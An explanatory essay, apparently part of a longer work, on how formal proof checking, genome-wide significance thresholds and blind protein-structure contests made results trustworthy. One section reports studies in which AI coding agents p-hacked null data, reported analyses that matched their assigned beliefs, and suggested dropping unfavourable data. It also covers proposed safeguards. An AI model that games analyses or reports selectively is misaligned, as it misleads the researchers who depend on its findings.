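Flyspeck relied on proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs that a computer can check. A user first writes a formal statement, which is the theorem's claim in the program's own language, and then a proof. Here is a very small example for the proof assistant Lean:

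```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. A and B are any two propositions, such as "it is cold" and "it is raining", and ∧ means "and". The theorem states that if we have a proof h of "A and B", we can prove "B and A". The proof follows `:=`. A small part of the program, called the kernel, works out what each piece of it proves:

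| Piece of the proof | What it proves | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| h | A ∧ B | given |
| h.2 | B | the second half of an "and" |
| h.1 | A | the first half of an "and" |
| ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ | B ∧ A | two proofs joined by "and" |

The last line matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the user had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because that proves A ∧ B rather than B ∧ A. The check does not depend on what A and B mean or on who wrote the proof.

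A real proof may take millions of such steps, so proof assistants include large programs that help users find them. These programs may contain mistakes, but the kernel checks every step they produce. HOL Light, the main proof assistant in Flyspeck, has a kernel with ten rules and three axioms. *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* reports that this kernel is fewer than 500 lines long, short enough for people to check by hand. A reader who trusts the kernel and the computer that runs it can believe a proof of any length without reading it.

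The kernel itself could be wrong, which is a reason to keep it simple. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, separate program can check, so a sceptic can write their own checker. Mark Adams exported the main part of the Kepler proof from HOL Light and ran it successfully in another system, HOL Zero. This gave an independent check on HOL Light's kernel, much as Lean's extra checkers do for Lean's official kernel.

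### The two theorems, checked

Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, began in 2000 by proving that part of Robertson and colleagues' program was correct. He then wondered whether he had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do. The only way to be sure was to formalise the whole theorem, which he and his collaborators completed in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq.

Some configurations involve about 20 million cases, far too many to write out as separate proofs. Gonthier instead proved that whenever his checking program returned "true" for a configuration, that configuration was reducible. Coq could then run the program and use the answer as a step in the proof, just as it can establish that 2 + 2 = 4 by doing the addition. Gonthier's approach was very close to what McCarthy had asked for.

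The formal proof removed the main grounds for doubting the theorem, but it did not answer an objection from the mathematician Ian Stewart. He had complained that Appel and Haken's proof gave no reason why a suitable list of configurations should exist, which made the theorem look like a "monstrous coincidence". Gonthier found some new mathematics while formalising the proof, including what he believed was a new definition of a planar map. But nobody has found a proof without long case-checking, and *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) still uses a computer to check how its rules combine.

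Flyspeck was a much larger job. Hales estimates that it took 20 person-years of work by groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. The finished proof has about half a million lines. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time in the summer of 2014. A second run that autumn, on different computers in the Netherlands, gave identical results.

The work uncovered hundreds of small errors and one serious one. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that the serious error was in the most difficult section of the original proof and that they corrected it. The twelve referees had missed it. The team also found a bug in the program that listed the possible patterns of neighbours. The bug had not affected the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new one to miss two patterns. Because the team had rewritten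 much of the argument to make it easier to formalise, Flyspeck confirmed the theorem but did not show that the 1998 proof was free of errors.

### Reading the statement

A kernel can show that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they think it does. Flyspeck represents balls of radius 1 by their centres, which must be at least 2 apart. Its formal statement is that for every such arrangement there is a number c for which, whenever r is at least 1, the number N of centres within distance r of the origin satisfies

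N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

This inequality implies Kepler's claim about oranges. A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing both sides by r³ gives roughly the fraction of the container that the balls fill. That fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r shrinks towards zero, so the upper limit approaches π/√18, which is Kepler's figure of about 74%.

If someone had typed 3 instead of 2 as the minimum distance between centres, the statement would describe balls with gaps between them. It would still be true, and much easier to prove, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it without flagging an error. A mathematician has to catch that kind of mistake, but can do so by reading a few lines and the definitions behind them instead of half a million lines of proof.

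Flyspeck has a gap of this kind in the middle of the proof. The team had hoped to put everything into one proof assistant, as *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explained, but they used another system, Isabelle, to prove that their list of patterns was complete. Someone then translated that statement by hand into HOL Light, where the proof assumes it. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. For speed, Isabelle also ran part of the check as an ordinary program instead of passing each step through its kernel. So accepting the theorem means trusting somewhat more than one short kernel and one statement, though far less than the twelve referees had to trust.

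### Twenty-nine years and sixteen

| | Four-colour theorem | Kepler conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Proof announced | 1976 | 1998 |
| Published in full | 1977 | 2006 |
| Formal checking began | 2000 | 2003 |
| Formal checking finished | 2005 | 2014 |
| Years from announcement to formal proof | 29 | 16 |

The Kepler conjecture took less time overall, even though the formal work lasted about twice as long. Most of the difference comes from the 24 years before Gonthier started on the four-colour theorem. In 1986 McCarthy was not sure that computer science was ready for such a check, while Hales had usable tools and began before the journal had published his proof. Hales had a harder task, because Gonthier could start from a simplified proof that others had already verified.

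Many mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem long before 2005, but twenty years after Appel and Haken announced their proof, Robertson and colleagues wrote that it was still not fully accepted. For both the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, much of the delay came from translating an existing proof into a form that a kernel could check. An AI system that writes its proof in that form from the start skips this step.

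## Genetic association studies: a stricter threshold after years of false findings

In the 1990s, geneticists who studied common diseases could not tell which of hundreds of claimed genetic associations were true, even though most were statistically significant.

Genetic association studies compare how often a DNA variant occurs in people with and without a disease. If 30% of patients carry a variant and only 25% of healthy people do, that variant, or something near it, may raise the risk. Measuring variants was once slow and expensive, so early researchers tested only a few "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant. For depression, the most popular candidate was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that clears away the chemical messenger serotonin. It has a common variant with a short and a long form, which early laboratories could tell apart fairly easily.

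The first studies were promising, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results, and supporters kept finding explanations. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events had a stronger link with depression in people who carried the short form, so earlier studies might have failed because they ignored stress. Other researchers suggested that a different variant in the same gene was responsible. Joseph Weber had similarly defended his claim to have detected gravitational waves by pointing to differences between his detectors and everyone else's.

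### Six out of 166

*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2002) examined reported genetic associations across medicine. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six had held up consistently. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, "consistently" meant a positive result in at least 75% of the follow-up studies. One of the six was the link between the gene APOE and Alzheimer's disease.

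Well over half of the other 160 associations had been found again at least once, but a single repeat is weak evidence. If a variant has no effect and ten groups test it at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and groups that find nothing are less likely to publish. Still, some of these associations were probably real. A later analysis pooled the follow-up studies of 25 associations and supported eight, with very modest effects. For example, two variants linked to schizophrenia raised the odds of the disease by an estimated 12% and 7%.

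The studies were too small to detect such small effects reliably. The strongest variant in a depression study of about 480,000 people raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Researchers would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. In a review covering 2000 to 2009, the median study of how genes and environment combine had 345 people. A simple test on that many people would detect the depression variant about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate for a variant with no effect. In about a fifth of the cases where it detected the depression variant, it would get the direction of the effect wrong.

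### Eighteen famous genes

These figures led Border and colleagues (2019) to test the best-known depression genes properly in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. They identified 18 genes, each studied at least ten times before, and registered their main analysis plan in advance. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and looked for interactions with childhood trauma, recent trauma and poverty, which made it harder to argue that they had measured the wrong thing.

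For 16 of the 18 genes, the researchers could identify one variant that most earlier studies had used. They ran eight direct tests on each variant, with a lenient threshold of 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. One of the 128 tests passed, but the effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. Chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average. None of the interactions passed, including the one Caspi had made famous. As a set, the 18 genes had no stronger links with depression than other genes did.

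The remaining objection was that very large studies measure depression crudely. Border and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic exposures. Even then, their sample would almost certainly have revealed effects of the size that small studies can detect. The data also clearly showed that childhood trauma raises the risk of depression, which was already known, so this result served as a check on the method.

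Pooling the published studies had not exposed the problem. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists pooled analyses of 26 genes from the literature up to 2013, of which seven were significant. Border and colleagues retested five of those seven and confirmed none. Pooling reduces random error, but the pooled result is still biased if journals mostly publish positive results. In the 2000–2009 review, 96% of novel studies had a significant result, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

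### A million tests

In *Genome-wide association studies for common diseases and complex traits*, Hirschhorn and Daly (2005) expected that technology would soon let researchers scan the whole genome instead of guessing which few genes matter. A genome-wide association study uses a chip that reads hundreds of thousands of single-letter differences in each person's DNA.

Scanning the whole genome produces far more false positives. Genomes differ at many millions of places, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of neighbours largely repeat one another. In people of European ancestry, a full scan amounts to about a million independent tests. If none of the variants had an effect, a 5% threshold would give about 50,000 false positives.

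Geneticists therefore applied the 5% to the scan as a whole. They wanted at most a 5% chance of getting even one false positive. With a threshold t for each test, the expected number of false positives is 1,000,000 × t. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

t = 0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000005,

or 5 in 100 million, usually written 5 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of at least one false positive is then 1 − (1 − t)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is 4.9%. In standard deviations the threshold is about 5.5, compared with about two for Fisher's 5%. The million is a convention based on one group of populations. In people of African ancestry, neighbouring variants are less closely linked, which makes for more independent tests and calls for a stricter threshold.

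This rule guards only against chance findings, so journals and funders also came to expect replication in a separate sample. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* recounts that in June 2007 a working group of two American health institutes published advice in *Nature* on what should count as replication. The article also warns that even findings from well-designed scans can be very hard to replicate. Border and colleagues' data show why. They took the 16 strongest results from one large depression study and retested them in another sample. Three passed, and they had expected only two to seven to pass because the effects were so small. A failed replication is strong evidence against a claim only if the replication study was large enough to detect the effect.

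### The Wellcome Trust study

No single laboratory could recruit enough patients, so geneticists formed consortia. The best known is the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which published its main results in June 2007. The Sanger Institute's *Largest ever study of genetics of common diseases* (2007) describes the consortium as a £9 million project with 50 research groups and 200 scientists. For each of seven diseases, they compared about 2,000 British patients with the same 3,000 controls, so they did not need to recruit a new control group for each one.

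The scientists also tested their method. Half of the controls were people born in 1958 and the other half were blood donors. When the scientists compared the two halves, they found few differences, as expected. They also looked for associations that earlier work had firmly established and found all but two. One of the two missing variants had narrowly failed a quality check, and it showed a strong association when the scientists examined it anyway.

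The scan produced 24 strong signals, including nine for Crohn's disease and seven for type 1 diabetes, but found none for high blood pressure. The consortium's threshold was 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten times looser than the later standard. Even so, testing roughly 400,000 usable variants once for each of seven diseases should have produced only one or two false positives. About half of the signals matched earlier findings. By the time the paper appeared, other studies had confirmed all but one of the new signals they had retested, and the evidence on that one was unclear.

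*The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* calls the results "double-edged" but credits the study with compelling evidence that the approach worked. Researchers first proposed genome-wide association in 1996, according to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, so acceptance took about 11 years, much of it spent waiting for affordable chips. Researchers took longer to give up candidate-gene studies. Border and colleagues found no decline in the popularity of such studies of depression, and in 2019 they were still urging the field to abandon them.

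### How many positive findings are true?

The threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ limits false positives when nothing is there to find. Readers of a journal want to know something else, namely how likely a reported finding is to be true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for this:

share of positive findings that are true = (1 − β)R ÷ (R − βR + α).

R is the number of true hypotheses for every false one that researchers test. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and α is the significance threshold. For every false hypothesis tested, researchers get on average α false positives and (1 − β)R true positives. The formula divides the true positives by all positives, true and false.

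Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with 80% power. R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 10 ÷ 990, or about 0.01. At the 5% significance level, they will on average detect 8 of the 10 true effects, but 5% of the 990 false hypotheses, or 49.5, will also pass. So only 8 of the 57.5 positive findings, or about 14%, are true.

At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, more than 99.999% of positive findings would be true if power stayed at 80%. But a stricter threshold lowers power. With the same number of people, a study that had 80% power at the 5% level has only about 0.4% at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Getting back to 80% requires about five times as many people.

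| | 5% level | 5 × 10⁻⁸, same sample | 5 × 10⁻⁸, five times the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects found, out of 10 | 8 | 0.04 | 8 |
| False positives, out of 990 | 49.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 14% | 99.9% | over 99.999% |

The middle column shows the drawback of the rule. A laboratory that adopted the stricter threshold without recruiting more people would almost never report a false association, but it would also discover almost nothing. Even at its looser threshold, the Wellcome Trust study had an estimated 43% chance of detecting a common variant that raised risk by 30%. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* notes that many weaker effects remained undetected. Geneticists accepted missing real effects because they could look again with more people, whereas a false finding could occupy a field for years, as happened with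 SLC6A4.

The formula also shows that 5% was a reasonable threshold for anyone who trusted the biological reasons for choosing candidate genes. If half of the guesses had been right, about 94% of the significant results from well-powered studies would have been correct. In fact, far fewer than half were right, and the studies were too small.

The consortium's scientists used the same reasoning to defend their threshold, and rejected the idea that it should depend on the number of tests. They guessed that about 10 of a million regions would contain a detectable gene for a given disease, which puts the odds against any one region at 100,000 to 1. With 50% power and a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a positive result multiplies the odds in favour by 0.5 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷), or a million, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the finding is true. It is hard to choose between the two arguments on this evidence, because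 both lead to similar thresholds.

### What the threshold does not catch

A strict threshold can rule out luck, but not a bias that affects every sample in the same way. The main danger in genetics is population structure, or differences in ancestry within a sample. For example, a country might have 1,000 northerners and 1,000 southerners. A variant that does nothing occurs in 60% of northerners and 20% of southerners, and because of diet, 20% of northerners and 10% of southerners have a certain disease. Of the 300 patients, 120 northerners and 20 southerners carry the variant, or 47%. Of the 1,700 healthy people, 480 northerners and 180 southerners carry it, or 39%, so the variant looks harmful. A larger sample would only make the p-value smaller, and a second sample from the same country would replicate the false result.

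To guard against this problem, the Wellcome Trust scientists excluded 153 people with non-European ancestry. They also identified 13 regions of the genome that varied strongly across Britain, mostly from north-west to south-east, and none of their disease signals came from those regions. *Genetic and environmental influences on human dental variation* points out that comparisons within families avoid the bias altogether because relatives share their ancestry, though such studies need very large samples. Researchers can also look for the same association in a distant population. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* compared studies of 28 diseases in Europeans and East Asians and found that associations carried over well, which would be surprising if local ancestry had produced them.

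Even a genuine association does not show how a disease arises. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variant on the chip may only be near the one that affects the disease. More than 80% of the associations lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, so it is often unclear which gene is involved, let alone what it does. To find out, biologists have to do experiments on cells or animals.

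### Agents that run many analyses and report one

A genome scan has a known number of tests. But a researcher with one dataset and one question can keep trying different choices, such as whom to exclude and which outcome to use, until something is significant. AI agents make this much easier. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight, about 100 of which will pass the 5% significance level even if all are false.

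Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether agents behave like this. They simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked four leading agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". An agent that ran a single test chosen in advance would report a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Someone who ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

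Asking for something compelling invited trouble. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) instead told their agents to analyse the data rigorously, and varied only a short paragraph describing the agent's beliefs. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state began with nearly identical results. Their results then diverged, partly because they tried different analyses and partly because they chose to report ones that fit their beliefs. They still disagreed when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes.

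Reviewers who saw only a summary of the chosen analysis could rarely tell that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 reports across four topics, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The analysis itself often contained no error. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

AI agents do not always search for the answer someone wants. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people asked expected an agent to cherry-pick or search for significance, but a review of its logs and code in two projects found no significant cheating. The agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. But two projects are a small sample, and users can push an agent towards a positive result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) covers agents that help companies compare versions of a product.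 It describes users who asked for a reason to drop an inconvenient date, and sessions in which the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days. The company in the paper now audits finished sessions for such requests.

This kind of audit needs a record of everything the agent tried, like the automatic logs that Mo proposes. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor* proposes a program that cannot test a hypothesis without updating the running count. Miao and colleagues use the logs to calculate an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among all the acceptable analyses of the same data. For the immigration question, agents produced thousands of such analyses for about $100. Of the earlier reports by human teams, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of this collection. A typical result can still be wrong if every analysis shares the same bias, as with the northerners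 and southerners.

Geneticists divide 0.05 by the number of tests, but doing the same with an agent's logged analyses is not a reliable correction either. Geneticists fix their list of tests before they see the data, while an agent decides what to try next after seeing the last result. Some agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments adjusted for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues propose resetting the agent and running it again on many random portions of the data. If the agent chooses the same analysis twice as often when the p-value looks good as it does overall, they would double the reported p-value, for example from 0.03 to 0.06. In their simulations, this brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%. The method requires many runs and does not account for a human who changes the instructions after seeing a result.

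New data are a simpler remedy where they can be obtained. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in much of science only experiments and independent replication can settle a claim, however many analyses agents produce. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adapts the idea to studies that use a language model to label their data. The researcher commits to an analysis in advance and runs it on the next model released, which nobody can have tried beforehand. With an ordinary dataset, a researcher can lock away half and let an agent search the rest freely. The agent then has to name one analysis, which is run once on the locked half. Halving the sample reduces the power, but the p-value from that run is valid no matter how many analyses the agent tried before.

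## Protein structure: withheld data and blind prediction contests

Crystallographers began setting aside part of their data in the 1990s, after they learned that a wrong structure can fit the data used to build it well. Many of them study proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs will bind to it.

To find a protein's shape, a crystallographer grows a crystal of it and fires X-rays at the crystal, which scatters them into thousands of spots. Each spot comes from a wave, and its brightness gives the wave's height but not its phase, meaning where the peaks fall. A map of the crystal's electrons requires both, so she has to get the phases another way, such as by adding heavy atoms to the crystal. She then builds a model of the protein into the map and adjusts it until the spots it predicts are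 close to the ones she measured.

The traditional measure of this fit is the R value. It is the sum of the differences between the measured and predicted strengths of the spots, divided by the sum of the measured strengths. A model with its atoms placed at random has an R value of about 59%. *Model versus experimental data* (Kleywegt, 2006) reports that for years crystallographers took anything below 25% as a sign that a model was essentially correct. But a modeller can make R almost arbitrarily low by adding more adjustable quantities or discarding inconvenient data. Some crystallographers deliberately traced protein chains wrongly and could still refine these models to deceptively low R values.

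### The free R value

Axel Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992). Before fitting the model, the crystallographer sets aside a random share of the spots, typically 5–10%. She fits the model to the rest, then calculates R separately for the spots she set aside. A correct model should predict those spots nearly as well as the ones it was fitted to.

Here is a toy example with five spots:

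| Spot | Used for | Measured | Predicted by the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fitting | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | fitting | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| 3 | fitting | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | testing | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | testing | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The ordinary R value is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, which looks excellent. The free R value is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The large gap suggests that the modeller has fitted noise. Brünger advised caution about any model with a free R value above 40%. According to *PDB_REDO*, many crystallographers kept working without the test until the mid-1990s.

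### Five papers and a reversed sign

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry molecules across bacterial membranes. The group got its phases from heavy atoms, which make the two spots in certain pairs differ slightly in brightness. The sign of each difference matters, and a program written in the laboratory had reversed it by swapping the two spots in every pair.

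This turned the map into its mirror image without making it look any worse. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, deliberately reversed the signs in data from two other proteins. For one of them, a standard quality measure was 73.5% with the correct signs and 73.6% with the reversed ones. In a sharp map, a crystallographer would still notice the mistake, because the coils in proteins normally wind to the right and the mirrored ones would wind to the left. But Chang's first map blurred details smaller than 4.5 ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), which made the direction of a coil very difficult to see. The group built normal coils into the mirrored map, which put practically every atom in the wrong place.

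The free R value of the first model was 45%, which should have been a warning. The group attributed it to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 slightly different copies of the model at once. That reduced the free R value to 38%, but the ordinary R value fell further, so the gap between them grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. The crystal also contained several nearly identical copies of the protein, which made some withheld spots resemble ones used in the fitting, so the withheld spots were not fully independent. For another version of MsbA, the wrong structure had a lower free R value (33%) than the later, correct one (36%).

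Jeffrey concludes that the group paid more attention to getting the free R value into a publishable range than to how well the model fitted the map. Withheld data can expose a mistake only if researchers don't keep changing the model until the result looks acceptable.

In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a related protein, and it did not match Chang's. That December, *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew three papers from *Science*. The other two retractions followed in 2007. Chang told Gawrylewski, a reporter for *The Scientist*, that he had not questioned the software at the time and now checks it constantly.

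Outsiders were unlikely to find the error sooner, because the group had released only one atom position per amino acid for some of the structures. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, at first relied on voluntary contributions. In the 1980s nearly 200 researchers signed a petition to make sharing a condition of publication. Guidelines published in 1989 recommended that authors deposit their coordinates but left the measured data optional (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020, *The data universe of structural biology*). The archive began requiring the measured data in February 2008. Since then anyone has been able to recalculate a new structure's free R value or build a different model from the same data.

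### Predicting structures nobody has published

A crystallographer who calculates a free R value already has the withheld data and can look at them or try again. A contest can prevent this by keeping the answer from competitors until they have submitted their predictions, which are called blind predictions.

In principle, researchers can work out the shape of many proteins from their amino acid sequences alone. Before the 1990s, they usually tested their prediction methods on structures that were already public. Even careful people may tilt their predictions towards an answer they know, as *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out. Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run blind tests of these methods every two years.

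Laboratories tell CASP's organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and keep them out of papers, preprints and talks until the predictions are in. The organisers publish only the sequences. Teams submit their models, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each one, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. The CASP (2026) rules also bar assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge. Physicists tested LIGO's analysts in a similar way, but they used planted signals, whereas CASP uses real structures.

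The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid is from its correct position. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of that position. If 60 of a protein's 100 amino acids are within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) ÷ 4 = 82.5.

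GDT is more complicated than an average error, but a single misplaced amino acid distorts it less. Suppose one model has 99 amino acids exactly right and one 50 Å away, while another has all 100 misplaced by 5 Å. The root-mean-square error, a common kind of average, is 5 Å for both. Their GDT scores are 99 and 25, which better reflect how useful the models are.

### AlphaFold 2

For two decades the assessors mostly asked whether the predictions were any use. In 2018 the best methods got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, which achieved a median GDT score of 92.4. In their 2021 paper in *Nature*, John Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 Å along the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain, compared with 2.8 Å for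 the next best team. AlphaFold 2's median error was smaller than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a protein, which is about 1.5 Å. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, called the result "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*.

DeepMind could explain how it had designed and trained AlphaFold 2, but nobody could follow how the network got from a particular sequence to a particular shape. Biologists accepted it anyway, mainly because of how CASP works. The test structures were unpublished, so AlphaFold 2 could not have memorised them, and it predicted too many of them well for luck to be a plausible explanation. The assessors also judged every team by the same measures, which they had developed over earlier rounds, long before AlphaFold existed.

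The result was so good that some of the organisers worried about cheating. *Science* reported in 2020 that Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set an extra challenge, a membrane protein from an ancient group of microbes. His laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but had spent ten years failing to work out its structure from them, so there was no answer to leak. His team used AlphaFold's model as a starting point for the phases missing from the data and solved the structure in about half an hour. This was a strong test because a badly wrong model would not have fitted X-ray data that AlphaFold had not used to produce it.

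Some predictions have exposed mistakes in experiments. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that an assessor in the 2024 round used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to three experimental structures. They also write that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" the structure prediction problem for single proteins. Scientists accepted that result quickly compared with Avery's DNA result, which took years, but the field had already spent 26 years building the test. The organisers endorsed the result as soon as they announced it, DeepMind released the code the following July, and Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

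### How confident is the prediction?

A biologist needs to know whether to trust the prediction for her own protein, which a good contest record cannot establish. AlphaFold 2 therefore gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is the network's estimate of how well the prediction would match an experiment on the local distance difference test. The test takes the distances from an amino acid to its neighbours within 15 Å and calculates the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average of the four figures, as with GDT.

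Anyone can check the calibration of such a score using structures made public after the network was trained. Jumper and colleagues did this for 10,795 protein chains. The estimates were close on average, with chains predicted to score 80 actually scoring about 79. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains could still score much higher or lower than predicted.

CASP tested the scores differently in 2024. For each of 24 proteins, the organisers took about 8,000 models of varying quality and asked which method could pick out the best one. When AlphaFold 2's own scores were used to choose, the median gap between the best model and the chosen one was 0.02 (for example, 0.90 against 0.88). For good methods from other groups, the gap was about 0.05.

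AlphaFold's confidence scores are harder to interpret where two proteins touch. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts them into probabilities by comparing past scores with known results. For example, if 60 out of 100 past predictions with a certain score were good enough, the next prediction with that score gets a probability of 60%. This makes the scores easier to use, but it cannot make them better at separating good predictions from bad ones because it keeps them in the same order.

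### Where the predictions fall short

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Methods*, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions directly with X-ray data. They used 102 electron density maps made without reference to the published models, to avoid biasing the comparison. The correlation between prediction and map averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published models. The predictions typically differed from the published structures by 1.0 Å, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.6 Å. Some parts that AlphaFold had marked as very reliable were bent or turned the wrong way. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and doing an experiment when the details matter.

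These findings are compatible with AlphaFold 2's high scores in CASP because of how GDT is calculated. An amino acid gets full marks if it is within 1 Å of its correct position, and the side chains that stick out from the backbone aren't scored, though drugs often bind to them. A biologist who wants to know a protein's overall shape can usually rely on the prediction, but a chemist designing a drug needs more precision.

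CASP has extended the contest to harder problems, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues' results for 2024 vary widely:

| What teams had to predict | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as close to experiment as measurement errors allow, except for some large proteins |
| Contacts between proteins in a complex | Typical score of about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor for 3 of 8 |
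| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | AlphaFold 3 within about 1 Å for roughly half |
| How strongly such molecules bind | Rank correlation of 0.42 |
| RNA with no similar known structure | Almost all poor |

A rank correlation of 0.42 means the method orders about 71% of pairs of molecules correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the teams the experimental structures did not help.

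AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across many species, they are probably in contact. An antibody and the virus it attacks have no such shared history, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* explains that this is one reason the complexes they form are hard to predict. The problem with RNA is that there are far fewer known structures to learn from.

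The drug results may also overstate the programs' accuracy. Most of the molecules in the 2024 test bind to well-known drug targets, and the Protein Data Bank already contained similar pairs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmark in which accuracy dropped sharply for new kinds of complex. To find out why, Matthew Masters and colleagues in 2025 took a protein that binds the molecule ATP and replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of what holds ATP there, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put it in the same pocket. The programs had apparently learned where ATP usually goes in such proteins without learning the physics that holds it there.

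Newer systems have made progress on these problems. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, released a report on the IsoDDE system. Clinical Laboratory International reports that IsoDDE substantially improves on AlphaFold 3 in placing drug-like molecules, modelling antibodies and estimating how strongly molecules bind.

General-purpose AI models can now predict protein structures too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that leading coding agents do reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. The agents are also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so they lack the reliable confidence score that made AlphaFold 2 so useful. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) reports that general models beat the best automated methods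 of the early CASP rounds on the same task. However, those early structures have been public for decades, so they may have been in the models' training data. Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with stricter controls for memorisation and concluded that it was relying on recall.

### The contest after AlphaFold

A blind contest needs a steady supply of unpublished answers. Laboratories provided CASP with about 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds. CASP now needs difficult targets, so for the 2026 round the organisers asked mainly for structures that AlphaFold 3 predicts poorly. They acknowledge that this makes a good set harder to collect.

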